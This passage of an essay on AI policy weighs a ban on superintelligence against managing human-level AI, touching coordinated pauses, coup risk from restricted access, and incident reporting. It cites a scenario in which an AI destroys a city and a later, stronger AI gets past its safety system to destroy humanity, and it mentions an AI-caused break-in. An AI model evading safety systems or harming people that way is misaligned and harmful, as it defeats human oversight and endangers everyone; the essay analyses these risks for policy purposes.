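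In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable way for several companies in different countries to slow down or pause together, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It argued that a company that stopped alone would let another take the lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a wider slowdown in September. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

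Amodei thinks the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But he doesn't think Anthropic's standards are anywhere near good enough for superintelligence. Someone could accept both judgements and support managing human-level AI carefully while banning development beyond that level.

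### Where the two aims conflict

A ban on superintelligence would prolong the dangers of human-level AI. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt they propose might have to last for decades. If human-level systems carried a 1% risk of a global catastrophe each year, the risk over 20 years would be about 18%. A halt could still be much safer than building superintelligence, but governments would have to use the time to protect hospitals, screen orders for dangerous biological materials and decide whom military AI should obey.

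Restricting the most capable models to a few trusted people makes them harder for criminals to use, but it also gives those people an advantage over everyone else, which is one way a coup could happen. A treaty that put most of the world's chips in monitored sites would raise the same problem. Independent inspectors would help, as long as they didn't all answer to the same government.

Accidents present a harder conflict, because Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is one of the likelier ways for people to agree on a ban. They imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, but they want safety researchers to put more effort into making sure that accidents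 lead to bans. Someone worried about human-level AI would still want to prevent harm like the destruction of the city.

They expect an accident to lead to a ban only if it is large, AI clearly caused it and a small change to the system wouldn't have prevented it. By that standard, the Hugging Face attack was unlikely to lead to a ban. AI clearly caused it, but the damage was limited, and OpenAI's ordinary customer setup seems to make such break-ins much rarer. Even large harms don't always lead to bans, since cars kill more than a million people a year and are still legal.

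But near-accidents might also be enough, and people can learn from them without anyone being hurt. This is a strong reason to require developers to report incidents promptly and let outsiders investigate them. The reports would help other companies fix the same faults and give governments evidence about whether the faults were becoming more dangerous as AI improved.
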